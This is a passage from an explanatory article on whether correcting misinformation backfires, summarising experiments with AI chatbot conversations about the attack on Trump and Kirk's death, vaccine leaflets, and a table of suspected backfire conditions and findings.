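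This is consistent with the experiment in which a model without evidence achieved so little, because the researchers there had banned reasoning as well as facts. The model used after the attack on Trump could still explain that an unanswered question isn't evidence of a plot. An assistant could say much the same about an unexplained death after a vaccination, and admitting that the cause is still unknown need not make people more suspicious.

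The conversations with the AI did not reliably raise trust in the official account of the attack on Trump, perhaps because officials had given so little of one. The conversations also did not seem to make people more suspicious of later events. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, people who had talked to the AI about the first attack were less likely than other participants to think that the truth would stay hidden. People who had discussed Kirk's death were neither more nor less inclined to believe in a conspiracy behind a later attack on a church in Michigan.

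### The conditions side by side

The table shows where researchers have tested each suspected condition and which way people's responses shifted. A correction that only works less well under a condition has not backfired. Most of the AI experiments in the table measured beliefs or opinions rather than willingness to vaccinate, which fell in the 2014 MMR experiment. The HPV trial that compared two chatbot styles did measure willingness, but style is not one of the conditions listed here.

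| Suspected condition | Where tested | Direction found |
|---|---|---|
| Identity threat | On vaccines, with leaflets; elsewhere, with AI | Leaflets: willingness to vaccinate fell among doubtful parents in 2014, with no reliable change among the most concerned in 2023. AI: weaker corrections but no average backfire; some hardening over defence spending, where there was no false claim to correct |
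| New myths | On vaccines, with comments labelled as AI; elsewhere, with obscure claims | No backfire on vaccines; a few small and inconsistent ones elsewhere |
| Frightening content | On vaccines, with photographs and stories; untested with AI | Mixed: belief in the autism myth or fear of side effects rose in some experiments but not in 2023 |
| Mistrust | On vaccines and COVID conspiracy theories, with AI | Weaker corrections; no average backfire |
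| Open persuasion | Elsewhere (conspiracy theories) | Belief fell about as much as usual |
| Missing evidence | Elsewhere (conspiracy theories) | Belief fell about a third as much as usual |
| Wrong answers | Elsewhere (political headlines and conspiracy theories) | Belief moved towards the wrong answer, which is misinformation and not a correction that backfired |
| Tailoring to pseudoscientific beliefs | On vaccines, with messages written by AI | No benefit overall; attitudes to vaccines worsened among some strong believers |
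| Treating a true story as a myth | Untested | Unknown |
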